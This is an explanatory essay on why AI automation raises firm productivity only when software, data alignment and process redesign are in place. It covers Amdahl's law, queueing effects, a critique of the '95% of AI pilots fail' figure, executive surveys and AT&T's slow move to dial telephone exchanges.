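# What organisations need in place before AI automation pays: software, data and process redesign

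## Why automating a task need not make a firm more productive

Automation means giving machines or software work that people did before. For a single task, its benefit is usually measured in time, such as how long a clerk needs to find a file or draft a letter with and without the tool. For a whole firm, economists use labour productivity (output or value added per worker or per hour worked) and total factor productivity (the output that measured labour, capital and materials do not account for). A large gain on a task can leave the firm's measured productivity unchanged, and this has so far been the common pattern with artificial intelligence (AI).

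AI produces real gains on individual tasks, but firms report much smaller ones. *Queue & AI* (2026), a paper on how AI changes delays in a workflow, cites a review that puts the task gains at 20–60% in randomised trials and 15–30% in field experiments. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, so it misses most of a year in which AI changed quickly. But a later survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) in *The state of AI in 2026*, found a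 similar gap. In that survey, 80% of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, while 37% credited it with any part of their organisation's operating earnings, about the same share as a year earlier. In November 2026, executives and consultants described the same gap to Peck (2026) for *AI's anti-change agents*, with software engineering as the exception.

Low use may explain part of the gap. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. National statistics are also inconclusive. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) shows that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than in the US economy as a whole since generative AI arrived. For the whole economy, *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International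 Business Times, 2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent productivity growth to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

Another explanation is that the gains from AI depend on whether a firm has already recorded its work in software, connected its systems, made its records consistent and redesigned its processes around the new tool. An ordinary insurance claim illustrates each of these steps.

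### One claim, five steps

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a house, the food in the freezer spoils, and the owner claims on the home insurance. At intake, the insurer receives a form and photographs. At record lookup, it finds the policy and checks that it was in force. At assessment, it decides whether the policy covers the loss and how much the insurer owes. Someone authorised to do so then approves the sum, and the insurer pays.

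Suppose the insurer buys an AI model to do the assessment. The model can use only the data that reaches it. Digitisation means turning records and steps of work into data that software can read and act on. A scanned form in an archive is perhaps halfway there, because a person can read it on a screen but software has no record of which number is the date of the loss. The policy may sit in a legacy system, which is old software that the insurer still depends on but that is hard to change or connect. The insurer needs that system to have an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. Without an API, a clerk has to read the policy off one screen and type it into the next, so even a fast model cannot complete the assessment until the clerk has finished.

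Even when systems are connected, their records may not match. The claims system may file a customer under a telephone number, while the policy system uses a policy number. Both may have a field labelled "claim date", where one stores the date of the storm and the other the date the customer reported it. An experienced clerk handles such mismatches easily, but a program may join the wrong records and pay the wrong person. Data alignment means making records in different systems use the same identifiers, definitions and formats, so that software can combine them.

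Process redesign changes the order of the steps, who does them and who decides, rather than speeding up one step. If a supervisor approves every claim, however small, the insurer might instead send claims below a set sum straight to payment and have the supervisor check a sample. This does not strictly require new technology, but a manager may be willing to do it only once the assessments are reliable.

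We use "software-mature organisation" as a descriptive term, not an established measure, for an organisation that records its work in software, has systems that can exchange data, and routinely changes its software and processes. This maturity matters most when a firm moves from a pilot to production use. A pilot is a limited trial, usually with few users and specially prepared data, such as two hundred of last spring's claims with records that an analyst has already matched. Production use is routine use in live work, connected to the systems on which that work runs. A good pilot shows that the model can assess claims, but not that those systems will supply the right policy record when claims arrive after a storm.

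Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a real system for claims like the freezer example. The insurer launched it in Australia in July 2025 for food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars. It uses seven AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps by using software tools. They check the cover, compare the claim with weather data, look for fraud, calculate a payout and write a summary for a person, who makes the payment decision. The agents finish in under five minutes, and the total time per claim fell from several days to one day or a few hours. A second company document, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, puts the earlier figure at about seven days and reports that Allianz's German pet insurance processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. There, software extracts the text of an invoice, checks fields such as the date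 and policy number against the policy data, and passes uncertain cases to staff. This check is possible only because the policy data are already in a form that software can read. All these figures are the company's own, concern its simplest claims, and are about speed, not cost or profit.

### What one faster step is worth

Take an invented claim that needs 100 minutes of staff time in all, of which record lookup takes 20. AI makes the lookup five times faster, so it now takes 4 minutes and the whole claim takes 84. The process runs 100/84, or 1.19, times as fast. In general, if a step takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same, the speed-up of the whole is

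S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

which for this claim is 1/(0.8 + 0.2/5) = 1.19. This is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and comes from computing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives its original use: when part of a program has to run in sequence, adding processors can never speed up the whole by more than 1/(1 − f), where f is now the part that the processors can share. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same formula to AI in chip design. With f again at 0.2, a tool that is 20 times faster yields 1.235, and an infinitely fast one yields 1.25.

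Making the step five times faster therefore captures most of the available gain. An insurer that replaces a good lookup tool with an excellent one will gain little more, which may be one reason why rapid progress in AI models has changed the survey answers so little.

The result depends heavily on whether one counts working time or total time. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) reports an insurer's estimate that applications spent 22 days in process, while staff worked on them for 17 minutes. The rest of the time, the applications were waiting or being passed from desk to desk. Software that did all the work instantly would have cut the 22 days by only 17 minutes. The Australian claims are a milder case, in which the agents need less than five minutes but the customer may still wait a day, nearly all of it outside the agents' part of the process.

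The formula assumes that steps follow one another, but *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that some steps in real workflows run side by side. Speeding up one of these may save no elapsed time if another takes longer anyway. The formula also holds everything else fixed. If AI made all five steps five times faster, the whole claim would go five times faster too, and an organisation can use the time saved to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. Despite these limits, the arithmetic shows that a firm's gain cannot be inferred from the gain on one task.

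Even the 1.19 is only a potential gain. At 30 claims a day, saving 16 minutes on each frees eight hours of staff time. If seven clerks share the work, each gains a little over an hour. The insurer cannot cut one of the seven jobs without reorganising the work, and it cannot process more claims than its customers send. Output per hour stays the same unless the insurer gives the clerks other useful work or reduces their hours. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this as a general problem: better AI raises output if people spend less time on each task and use the time saved for further tasks, but often they do not adjust enough.

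Extra output from one step may also just pile up before the next. After a storm, an insurer might use AI to assess 60 claims a day instead of 40, while the supervisor can still approve only 40. The insurer would pay no more claims than before, and after five days 100 would be waiting for approval.

Less obviously, a queue can get longer even when the average job gets shorter. *Queue & AI* describes AI that drafts cheaply and human review that misses some errors, which come back later as rework. The average time per job falls, but a few jobs become very long. For a single reviewer and jobs that arrive at random, the standard Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait as

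W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − λE[S]))

where λ is the rate of arrival, S is the time that one job takes and E denotes an average. Because S enters squared, rare long jobs count for a great deal. Suppose that five claims arrive per hour and each takes the supervisor exactly 10 minutes. The average claim waits 25 minutes. Now AI prepares the files, so that nine claims in ten take 5 minutes, but the tenth contains a mistake that takes 50 minutes to untangle. The average job has shrunk from 10 minutes to 9.5, and the average wait has grown to about 55 minutes. These numbers are invented, and a lower error rate would reverse the result. They do show why a firm that measures only the average time per task can be puzzled by its own delays.

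In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem at their own employer, the developer of the AI model Claude, even though the company has built its work around AI. As staff adopted the tools, each person produced more code, sales and contracts, but human attention then became the bottleneck. Reading everything that their agents produced would have taken non-technical employees half of the working week, and they began to build tools to monitor the agents instead.

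### Point solutions and system solutions

If the delay lies between the steps, the remedy is to change how the steps fit together. One of Hammer's classic examples is Ford, which in the early 1980s employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. These staff compared the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice on 14 items of data, and spent most of their time on cases where the documents disagreed. Management expected new computers and tidier procedures to cut staff by about 20%. Ford then abolished the invoice. The purchasing department entered each order in a shared database, the clerk at the receiving dock checked the goods against it, and the computer matched three items and prepared the cheque. The number of staff fell by 75% where Ford introduced this process.

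Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer, did something similar with applications for policies. An application could pass through 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. The company gave each application to one case manager, whose workstation drew on the firm's various systems and provided expert advice. The average time fell to between two and five days.

Both stories combine the conditions that the freezer claim needed: shared records, data that agree, connected systems and a new division of labour. They are also a consultant's success stories. According to the management magazine strategy+business, researchers at Index, a consultancy that Hammer worked closely with, collected such anecdotes, and the collection became the foundation of a new consulting practice. Hammer himself called redesign an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result. We cannot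 tell from two successes how often other firms tried the same and failed.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish point solutions from system solutions. A point solution replaces or improves one task and leaves the surrounding process unchanged. A system solution is worthwhile only when several connected tasks change together. Their book *Power and Prediction* adds an intermediate category, the application solution, which *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change* summarises as a new procedure that a firm can adopt without altering the system around it. Goldfarb said in the IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think* that a point solution can usually deliver, at best, a slightly improved version of the old result. Faster record lookup is a point solution, whereas Ford's payment without invoices was a system solution. Ford's database would have been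 of little use if suppliers had kept sending invoices and clerks had kept matching them.

Connected tasks often belong to people who want different things, which makes system solutions harder than a diagram of steps suggests. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give a hospital example in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. Researchers had trained an AI on 246,265 emergency visits, and it predicted heart attacks better than the doctors did. A doctor can order a cheap stress test first or send the patient straight to catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries of the heart. Under the economists' rough, illustrative payoffs, doctors and administrators both prefer the stress test for a patient whose risk is 15%, and both prefer catheterisation at 99%. At 50%, the doctor still prefers the stress test but the administrator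 does not. If the AI replaces a vague estimate of 15% with a firmer one of 50%, it therefore creates a new disagreement. The hospital may have to change its billing or liability rules to settle it, or may decide not to use the tool.

### Why a firm can test both changes and reject both

Economists call two investments complements when each is worth more if the firm also makes the other. Write f(x, y) for a firm's profit, where x is 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it does not, and y is 1 if it has redesigned its process and 0 if it has not. The two are complements if

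f(1,1) − f(0,1) > f(1,0) − f(0,0)

On the left is what AI adds in a redesigned firm, and on the right is what it adds in an unchanged one. Take some invented profits:

| | Old process | Redesigned process |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 98 |
| With AI | 96 | 115 |

In the redesigned firm, AI adds 115 − 98 = 17. In the unchanged firm, it adds 96 − 100 = −4, because the insurer pays for the software but claims still wait for approval. Since 17 is more than −4, the inequality holds. Redesign also adds more with AI (115 − 96 = 19) than without it (98 − 100 = −2).

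Suppose the firm cautiously tries one change at a time. The technology department runs AI in the old process, sees profit fall from 100 to 96 and drops the idea. The operations department tries the new process without AI, sees profit fall to 98 and drops that too. Both departments measured correctly and made sensible decisions on that evidence, but the firm stays at 100 when making both changes together would have raised profit to 115. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change* credits the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts with the general result that such interactions can make it impossible to introduce a new system in a fully decentralised way. Someone needs authority over both changes and must be willing to fund them before either looks worthwhile. Early results can also mislead, because measured productivity may fall for a while after adoption before it rises above its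 old level, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

Adopting technology on its own can cause losses in practice. Agrawal and colleagues cite research by Dranove and others (2014) on electronic medical records in American hospitals. Six years after adopting these records, hospitals without a large local pool of health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit.

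But AI and redesign can be complements without either causing a loss when adopted alone. If the 96 in the table were 104 and the 98 were 103, AI would add 12 in the redesigned firm and 4 in the unchanged one. The two changes would still be complements, but each would be worth adopting alone, so a firm that tested them separately would accept both.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Firms need the right foundations before AI pays" can mean at least three things. It can mean that earlier investment raises the gain from AI, or that it is strictly required for any gain, or that it merely marks firms that are well managed and would have done well in any case. The cases to come, from telephone exchanges to AI agents, need reading against all three. Invented profits again show the difference, with the cost of the earlier investment left out:

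| Claim | Unprepared firm, without AI → with AI | Prepared firm, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier investment raises the gain | 100 → 104 | 100 → 115 |
| Earlier investment is strictly required | 100 → 100 | 100 → 115 |
| Earlier investment only marks good management | 100 → 105 | 120 → 125 |

If earlier investment is only a sign of good management, AI adds 5 at every firm. Someone who looks only at firms that use AI would still see 125 at those that had invested earlier and 105 at those that hadn't, and would wrongly conclude that the investment had added 20.

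A clear gain at one firm that really was unprepared would refute the claim that preparation is strictly necessary. Banks have used AI to improve fraud detection with little change to the overall workflow, as Agrawal and colleagues note. This is evidence against the idea that redesign is always necessary, but not against a need for digital records, which banks had long before. The same applies to a well-known field experiment cited by Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) in *Position*. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15% on average, but their employer was a software company. One condition may well be strictly necessary while another is not. The economists who coined "system solution" do not themselves insist on strict necessity. They told VentureBeat, in *How AI adoption has yet to reveal its real potential*, that many opportunities remain for point solutions that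 disrupt little.

It is harder to tell whether redesign increases the gain from AI or is just a sign of good management. The firms that Tinkoff and colleagues call high performers, about 6% of respondents, redesign their workflows around AI instead of inserting AI into existing ones. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Both findings are consistent with redesign increasing the gain, but they are equally consistent with capable managers who redesign workflows, buy good software, hire good people and would report high profits without AI. Some extra caution is also warranted because McKinsey sells advice on such changes and Anthropic sells the model. Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use is more common in firms that are already more productive,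 so a simple comparison of users with non-users is biased in AI's favour.

*Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (2007), a commentary on work by the economists Susan Athey and Scott Stern, explains why more data of the same sort would not help much. Good practices come in clusters, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of any one of them, and firms choose which practices to adopt, presumably those they expect to suit them. Athey and Stern's paper, *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (1998), shows that a valid test needs something that influences adoption but is unrelated to adopters' hidden advantages. For instance, if an insurer's regional offices received a new policy system in an order that depended only on the supplier's delivery schedule, a researcher could compare the effect of AI in offices with the system and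 offices still waiting for it. Random assignment would be better still, but few firms will let a researcher choose at random which departments to reorganise.

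## The claim that 95 per cent of AI projects fail

The most widely repeated figure about AI in firms comes from a study with no such comparison. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. All four authors had ties to Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together. A month later, Estrada's Fortune article *MIT report* (2025) brought the figure to a much wider audience, presenting it as the share of companies' generative AI pilots that were failing. Forbes and Inc. ran similar headlines.

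Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. (Fortune reported 150 interviews and 350 employees, a discrepancy that Rob Wiblin pointed out in a 2026 critique for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.) Companies do not announce a random selection of their projects, and people who agree to discuss AI with researchers may be unusually keen on it or unusually frustrated by it. The researchers concede most of these sampling problems in an appendix.

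### One in four, not one in twenty

The 95% figure comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool. General-purpose tools are chatbots such as ChatGPT. Task-specific tools do one job, such as reviewing contracts, and firms build or buy them. The last column below was calculated by division and does not appear in the chart.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Implemented, as a share of piloted |
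|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

Of every 100 organisations, 60 looked into a task-specific tool, 20 ran a pilot and 5 succeeded. One in four of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. The 95 per cent failure figure also includes the 80 organisations that never ran one.

This depends on reading each percentage as a share of all organisations. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) criticises the chart for not explaining its samples. If the 5% were a share of pilots, Fortune's version would be right. But the MIT NANDA study also reports that about 83% of chatbot pilots led to implementation. That is roughly 40% divided by 50%, so those two percentages must be shares of the same total. By the same reading, the rate for task-specific tools is 5% divided by 20%, or 25%.

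The paper adds to the confusion by using 5% for four different quantities. In the summary, it is variously the share of organisations with any return, the share of pilots "extracting millions in value" and the share of organisations that reached production. Later it is the share of custom tools that reach production. The chart supports at most one or two of these.

One in four is a poor estimate, although the arithmetic is correct. The authors say that their percentages are based on individual interviews. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, about ten piloted a task-specific tool and two or three succeeded. For three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and it does not account for any bias in how the authors found the organisations.

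### What counts as a failed pilot

In the chart, a task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix instead defines success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, plus a return measured six months after the pilot. If an insurer's tool handled claims every day and met its target for speed, but no executive had yet noticed a change in profit, it would be a success under the appendix's definition but a failure in the chart.

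Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor whom Raynovich quotes, concluded that "unsuccessful" here does not mean "zero returns". He called for the release of the full data or a retraction of the report. Wiblin added that a project which broke even, or was on course to make money the following year, would also have counted as a failure. The report acknowledges that six months may be too short for complex systems. The strict definition also applies only to task-specific tools, so some of the gap between 80% for chatbots and 25% for task-specific tools may come from a less strict standard for chatbots.

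A later survey shows that the failure rate depends on how failure is defined. In November and December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) asked 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations about their AI projects. They reported that 28% fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, while 20% failed outright. The other 52% fell in between, so the failure rate rises from 20% to 72% if it includes every project that fell short of full success.

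Even an accurate failure rate would not show whether the spending was worthwhile, because pilots are partly a cheap way to find out what does not work. Suppose an insurer runs four pilots at £50,000 each and abandons three. The fourth tool saves £300,000 in its first year, after its own running costs. The failure rate is 75%, yet the insurer is £100,000 ahead. If a pilot costs c and a success is worth v, pilots pay on average when the chance of success is greater than c/v, or one in six in this example.

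The reasons AI projects fail matter more than the failure rate in judging whether organisations need to invest before they automate. An insurer's pilot may end because the model makes too many mistakes, because staff dislike it, because the saving is too small, or because the tool worked on two hundred prepared claims but couldn't reach the live policy system. Only the last reason is good evidence that the insurer needed connected software first, and we can't work out how common that reason is from a figure that combines all four.

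### The older figure of 80%

People who quote the 95% figure often add that more than 80% of AI projects fail. They usually credit the second figure to RAND, an American research organisation, but it came from earlier research that RAND cited. For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), RAND researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers. The interviews can suggest why projects go wrong, but the researchers did not count projects, so they could not have calculated a failure rate. ITPro reported the figure's origin correctly, while Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presented it as RAND's own finding, as did many later accounts.

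Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that a similar figure, 85%, began as a prediction Gartner made in 2018. Gartner expected that, through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. Writers seem to have turned this forecast about wrong answers into a statistic about failed projects. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate most firms' use of generative AI.

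### What the authors blame

Challapally and colleagues' explanation for the stalled pilots seems, at first sight, to count against the need for prior investment. They write that the "core barrier to scaling is not infrastructure, regulation, or talent" but learning, because most tools do not retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve with use. If they are right, an insurer with perfect records and well-connected systems would be just as disappointed as any other insurer by a tool that kept repeating its mistakes.

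Some of their evidence fits this well. One lawyer's firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool, but the lawyer kept drafting with ChatGPT because the tool gave rigid summaries, even though its vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. Better databases at the firm would not obviously have helped. Sponsors and users also rated how often they met various obstacles, and none of the top five was a complaint about data or old software. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concerns about the quality of the model's output came second. The other three were poor user experience, weak executive sponsorship and difficult change management.

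But the report gives different explanations for why projects fail. Early on, it says custom tools stall because of "integration complexity" and poor fit with existing workflows. Later it says the dominant barrier is organisational design, meaning who has the authority to introduce a tool and who answers for the result, rather than integration or budget. That is much closer to a need for process redesign than to a shortcoming of the AI.

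The buyers quoted in the paper also talk about how tools connect with their systems and processes. One said that nobody would use a tool that did not plug into the firm's internal systems or Salesforce, a widely used customer-records system. Another said that most vendors did not understand how the company's approvals and data flows worked. Users complained that they had to supply too much context by hand each time. The paper classifies this as a failure to learn, but it may just as well be a failure to connect. A claims tool that can look up the customer's policy does not need a clerk to paste it in, and a tool can only remember past decisions that someone has recorded in a form it can read.

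The pattern of successes is similarly ambiguous. Tools that needed little configuration, such as those for call summaries, document automation and code generation for repetitive engineering tasks, did well, while tools that needed extensive customisation often stalled. Companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue ran the most pilots but moved the smallest share of them into full use. They took nine months or longer to do so, compared with about 90 days for the best mid-sized firms. Legacy systems in large companies could explain this pattern, but so could slower approvals or more ambitious projects.

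Gartner's survey of managers supports integration more clearly. Of those surveyed, 77% had at least one success, and Gartner reports that they attributed it mainly to building AI into existing workflows and systems and to full support from business executives. This favours connected software, but building AI into existing workflows does not fit easily with the idea that firms must redesign their processes first. Nor do some of the savings in *The GenAI Divide*, where companies saved $2–10 million a year by ending contracts for outsourced customer service and document processing, apparently without restructuring their own teams. However, bringing outsourced work back in-house changes who does it, which is a form of process redesign.

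A direct test would compare pilots at organisations that have connected systems with pilots at organisations that don't. The report's interview guide includes a question about whether AI tools integrate with core systems such as customer databases, but the researchers published no breakdown of the answers or of how they related to success. The report therefore cannot establish whether infrastructure matters.

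### Bought tools, built tools and the authors' interests

The other widely quoted figure from Challapally and colleagues is that partnerships with outside vendors reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that firms built themselves. If this is correct, a vendor may be able to supply some of the software skill a firm lacks.

The figures do not fit the rest of the report, however. Any average of 67% and 33% must lie between them, but the chart implies 25% for task-specific tools as a whole. One possible explanation is that "deployment" is an easier standard than "successfully implemented". Another is that the numbers are shares of all deployments rather than success rates, since their table is headed "% of Deployments" and they add up to about 100. A reader commenting at the newsletter thezvi raised the same suspicion.

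A share of deployments can differ greatly from a success rate. Suppose that firms started 30 internal builds and 10 partnerships, and that 4 of the builds and 8 of the partnerships reached deployment. Partnerships would make up 67% of deployments and builds 33%, but their success rates would be 80% and 13%. Calculating these rates requires knowing how many projects of each kind began, and the paper says it lacks precise data on this. It also warns that firms which choose partners may differ in skill and appetite for risk from firms which build alone, so even a real gap in success rates would not show that partnership caused the success.

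The report's recommendations also suit its authors' own work. Wiblin notes that two were MIT researchers working on frameworks for AI agents, one was a product manager for agents at Microsoft, and one had founded a start-up in the same field. The report recommends agents that remember and learn, preferably from an outside supplier. It lists NANDA itself, alongside Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, among the protocols that will determine which vendors succeed. These protocols are shared rules that let agents exchange data and requests with software or with one another.

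The paper's diagnosis could still be right even though its authors have an interest in the remedy. But the paper calls these protocols "infrastructure", and their main purpose is to connect systems. It is odd to claim that infrastructure is not the barrier and also that new infrastructure will decide who overcomes it. The critics have preferences too. Raynovich's firm maintains a database of more than 130 corporate AI projects and cites it against the 95% figure, but Raynovich admits that the firm deliberately collects successes.

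### What executives report

For firms in general, the survey by Yotzov and colleagues is much better evidence. Central banks run three of its four panels, in the United States, Britain and Germany, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. The American and British teams recruit executives by telephone, check who they are and pay them nothing, which removes one incentive for impostors. As the previous section noted, 69% of the firms used AI and about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over three years. (Press reports sometimes give "over 80%", which is how Yotzov and colleagues put it in the version of February 2026, before they revised the paper in March.)

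The nine-in-ten figure measures AI's effect on sales per employee across the whole firm, so it does not confirm that 95% of AI projects fail. It also includes firms that did not use AI. If the insurer whose faster record lookup freed eight hours of staff time a day has 1,000 employees who each work eight hours, the saving is 0.1% of total working time. Although the tool works well, an executive there would reasonably answer that AI had had no effect on the firm's productivity.

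The average effect across all four countries was a gain of 0.29% over three years. This figure is approximate because Yotzov and colleagues counted gains under 5% as 2.5% and larger gains as 7.5%. The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and 2.3% in the United States, although 60% of firms still expected none.

Another survey from the same winter looks more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned nearly 750 senior financial executives, mostly through a regular American survey that Duke University conducts with two Federal Reserve banks. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get an implied productivity gain. If AI raised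 a firm's revenue by 1% and cut its employment by 0.2%, for example, the implied gain would be 1.2%.

| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | November 2025 to January 2026 | 11 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 |
| Average past gain | 0.29% over three years | 1.8% in 2025 as reported directly; 0.6% implied |
| Average expected gain | 1.4% over the next three years | 3.0% in 2026 as reported directly; 1.8% implied |

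Much of the difference comes from how the executives understood productivity. Yotzov and colleagues defined it as sales per employee. Executives asked more loosely about output per worker may also count better service, quicker decisions or time freed for more valuable work, which don't necessarily increase sales. When Baslandze and colleagues calculate productivity from revenue and employment, the gain for 2025 is two-thirds smaller than reported. The mix of firms seems to matter less, because reweighting the sample to resemble the American economy only lowers the 1.8% figure to 1.7%.

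The typical firms also differ less than the averages do. In the more positive survey, too, the median firm reported no gain in 2025, and the implied gain was zero or less for at least three-quarters of firms. A minority with sizeable gains pulls up the mean. Some disagreement remains, since an implied gain of 0.6% in a single year is about twice what Yotzov and colleagues found over three years.

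Baslandze and colleagues think that the reported gains are mostly real and that revenue will follow. They note that the gain executives reported for 2025 roughly matches, sector by sector, the implied gain those executives expected for 2026. This would fit a delay of about a year, but it would also fit plain optimism, because the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same people. Actual revenue for 2026 will be a better test.

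AI use was rising quickly when the executives gave these answers. In Britain, where Yotzov and colleagues also ran a survey from February to April 2025, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% then to 71% by the winter. The share of executives who never used it themselves fell from 45% to 25%. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the national surveys twice a year from 2026. In McKinsey's later survey, the share of respondents who credited AI with any earnings had hardly changed in a year, so wider use may not have brought larger profits yet.

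A simpler explanation for the small effects may be that most firms had invested very little. The median firm in the American survey spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $35,000 in 2026. In *AI, productivity, and work*, a summary from June 2026, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues call adoption widespread but shallow. More than half of the spending goes on subscriptions, services and training, and much less on hardware or in-house software.

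When firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 were asked why, 42% said that the technology was immature, 36% said that their workforce was untrained and only 11% mentioned a lack of data. This is some evidence that poor records do not stop firms from starting. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because a firm that has never connected an AI model to its policy system has had no reason to check whether its customer numbers match. A firm that pays for a chatbot to draft letters doesn't need matching customer numbers either, so its small gain is little evidence of what deeper automation would require.

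## AT&T's telephone exchanges, 1889 to 1978

A much older technology gives a fuller view of what deeper automation requires, because the whole process is over and the company kept records of it. Early telephone users could not dial. They lifted the receiver and asked an operator for the person they wanted, and the operator joined the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. This task is known as call switching. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine for it in 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. (By the stricter standard of a fully automated office, Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, dates the company's start to December 1921.)

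Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose AT&T because the usual reasons for slow adoption did not apply to it. The company had capital, capable managers and a subsidiary that made its equipment, and it had studied automatic switching for years. It also had a lot to gain, since operators were more than half of its workforce by the 1920s. They argue that AT&T first had to adapt the machine and the business to each other, which took until about 1919. After that, they think, the delay was mostly because small exchanges did not repay the cost of conversion.

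Most customers had dial service well before the end of the 90-year period. It reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Once it had started, AT&T took about two decades to convert more than half of its network and nearly four more to convert the rest.

### Why switchboards became harder to run as they grew

A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of callers. For 100 subscribers that is 4,950 pairs, and for 10,000 it is 49,995,000, or 10,100 times as many. Operators had to be able to connect any of these pairs, though they never had to connect them all.

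In a small town, one operator could handle a whole call. In a large city, an "A" operator took the request and usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other party. Sometimes a third operator had to find a line between their two exchanges. At peak times an "A" operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour. Every new exchange gave operators another name to learn and more routes to choose from, so AT&T needed more and better operators as it grew. It made the shortage of operators worse by hiring almost exclusively young, white, American-born women. An internal memorandum of 1930 warned that, at its current growth rate, the company would soon need most of the women in that group.

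But counting pairs exaggerates the problem, because people who can reach a hundred times as many others don't make a hundred times as many calls. purplemotes' *dis-economies in communications networks*, a blog post analysing 1916 company accounts, estimates yearly operating expenses of $12.50 per telephone in a network of 1,000 telephones and $23.60 in a network of a million. Over that range, the number of possible pairs per telephone rises about a thousandfold, while the cost per telephone does not quite double. The figures cover all operating expenses, and large companies divided their customers among many exchanges, so the cost of switching alone may have risen faster. Still, larger networks cost more per customer, the reverse of the pattern in most industries.

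### What had to change besides the switch

AT&T tried automatic switching long before 1919. A 2022 draft of the same research, *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022), reports that a few dozen AT&T exchanges bought a small automatic system in the early 1900s, with poor results. A larger system, developed in 1903, neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines did not match operators on speed and errors until about 1917. AT&T then recommended them for large cities with several exchanges, and its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. Making the machines good enough therefore took up a good part of the first 30 years, and would have taken time in any organisation.

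But AT&T could not replace operators just by installing a good machine. One obstacle was the telephone number. In a city with several exchanges, a number was an exchange name followed by four digits. A caller could say the name to an operator but could not enter it on a dial with ten holes. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial the start of the name. For an exchange called Main, they would dial M-A-I, which is 6-2-4, and then the four digits. Feigenbaum and Gross think that dial service might have been impossible without this change. It was a kind of data alignment, in the sense used earlier, because it put exchange names into a form that the machine could use. The company also had to issue new directories and give every customer a telephone with a dial.

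Exchanges also had to find new ways to handle operators' other duties. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing, looked up numbers, helped callers who had got lost and summoned the police or a doctor. Exchanges had to rewire their premises or move to new ones, and hire people to maintain the machines. In the months before the change, they needed temporary operators for jobs that were about to disappear. Because most of the network was still manual, AT&T had to develop equipment that let dial and manual exchanges pass calls to each other.

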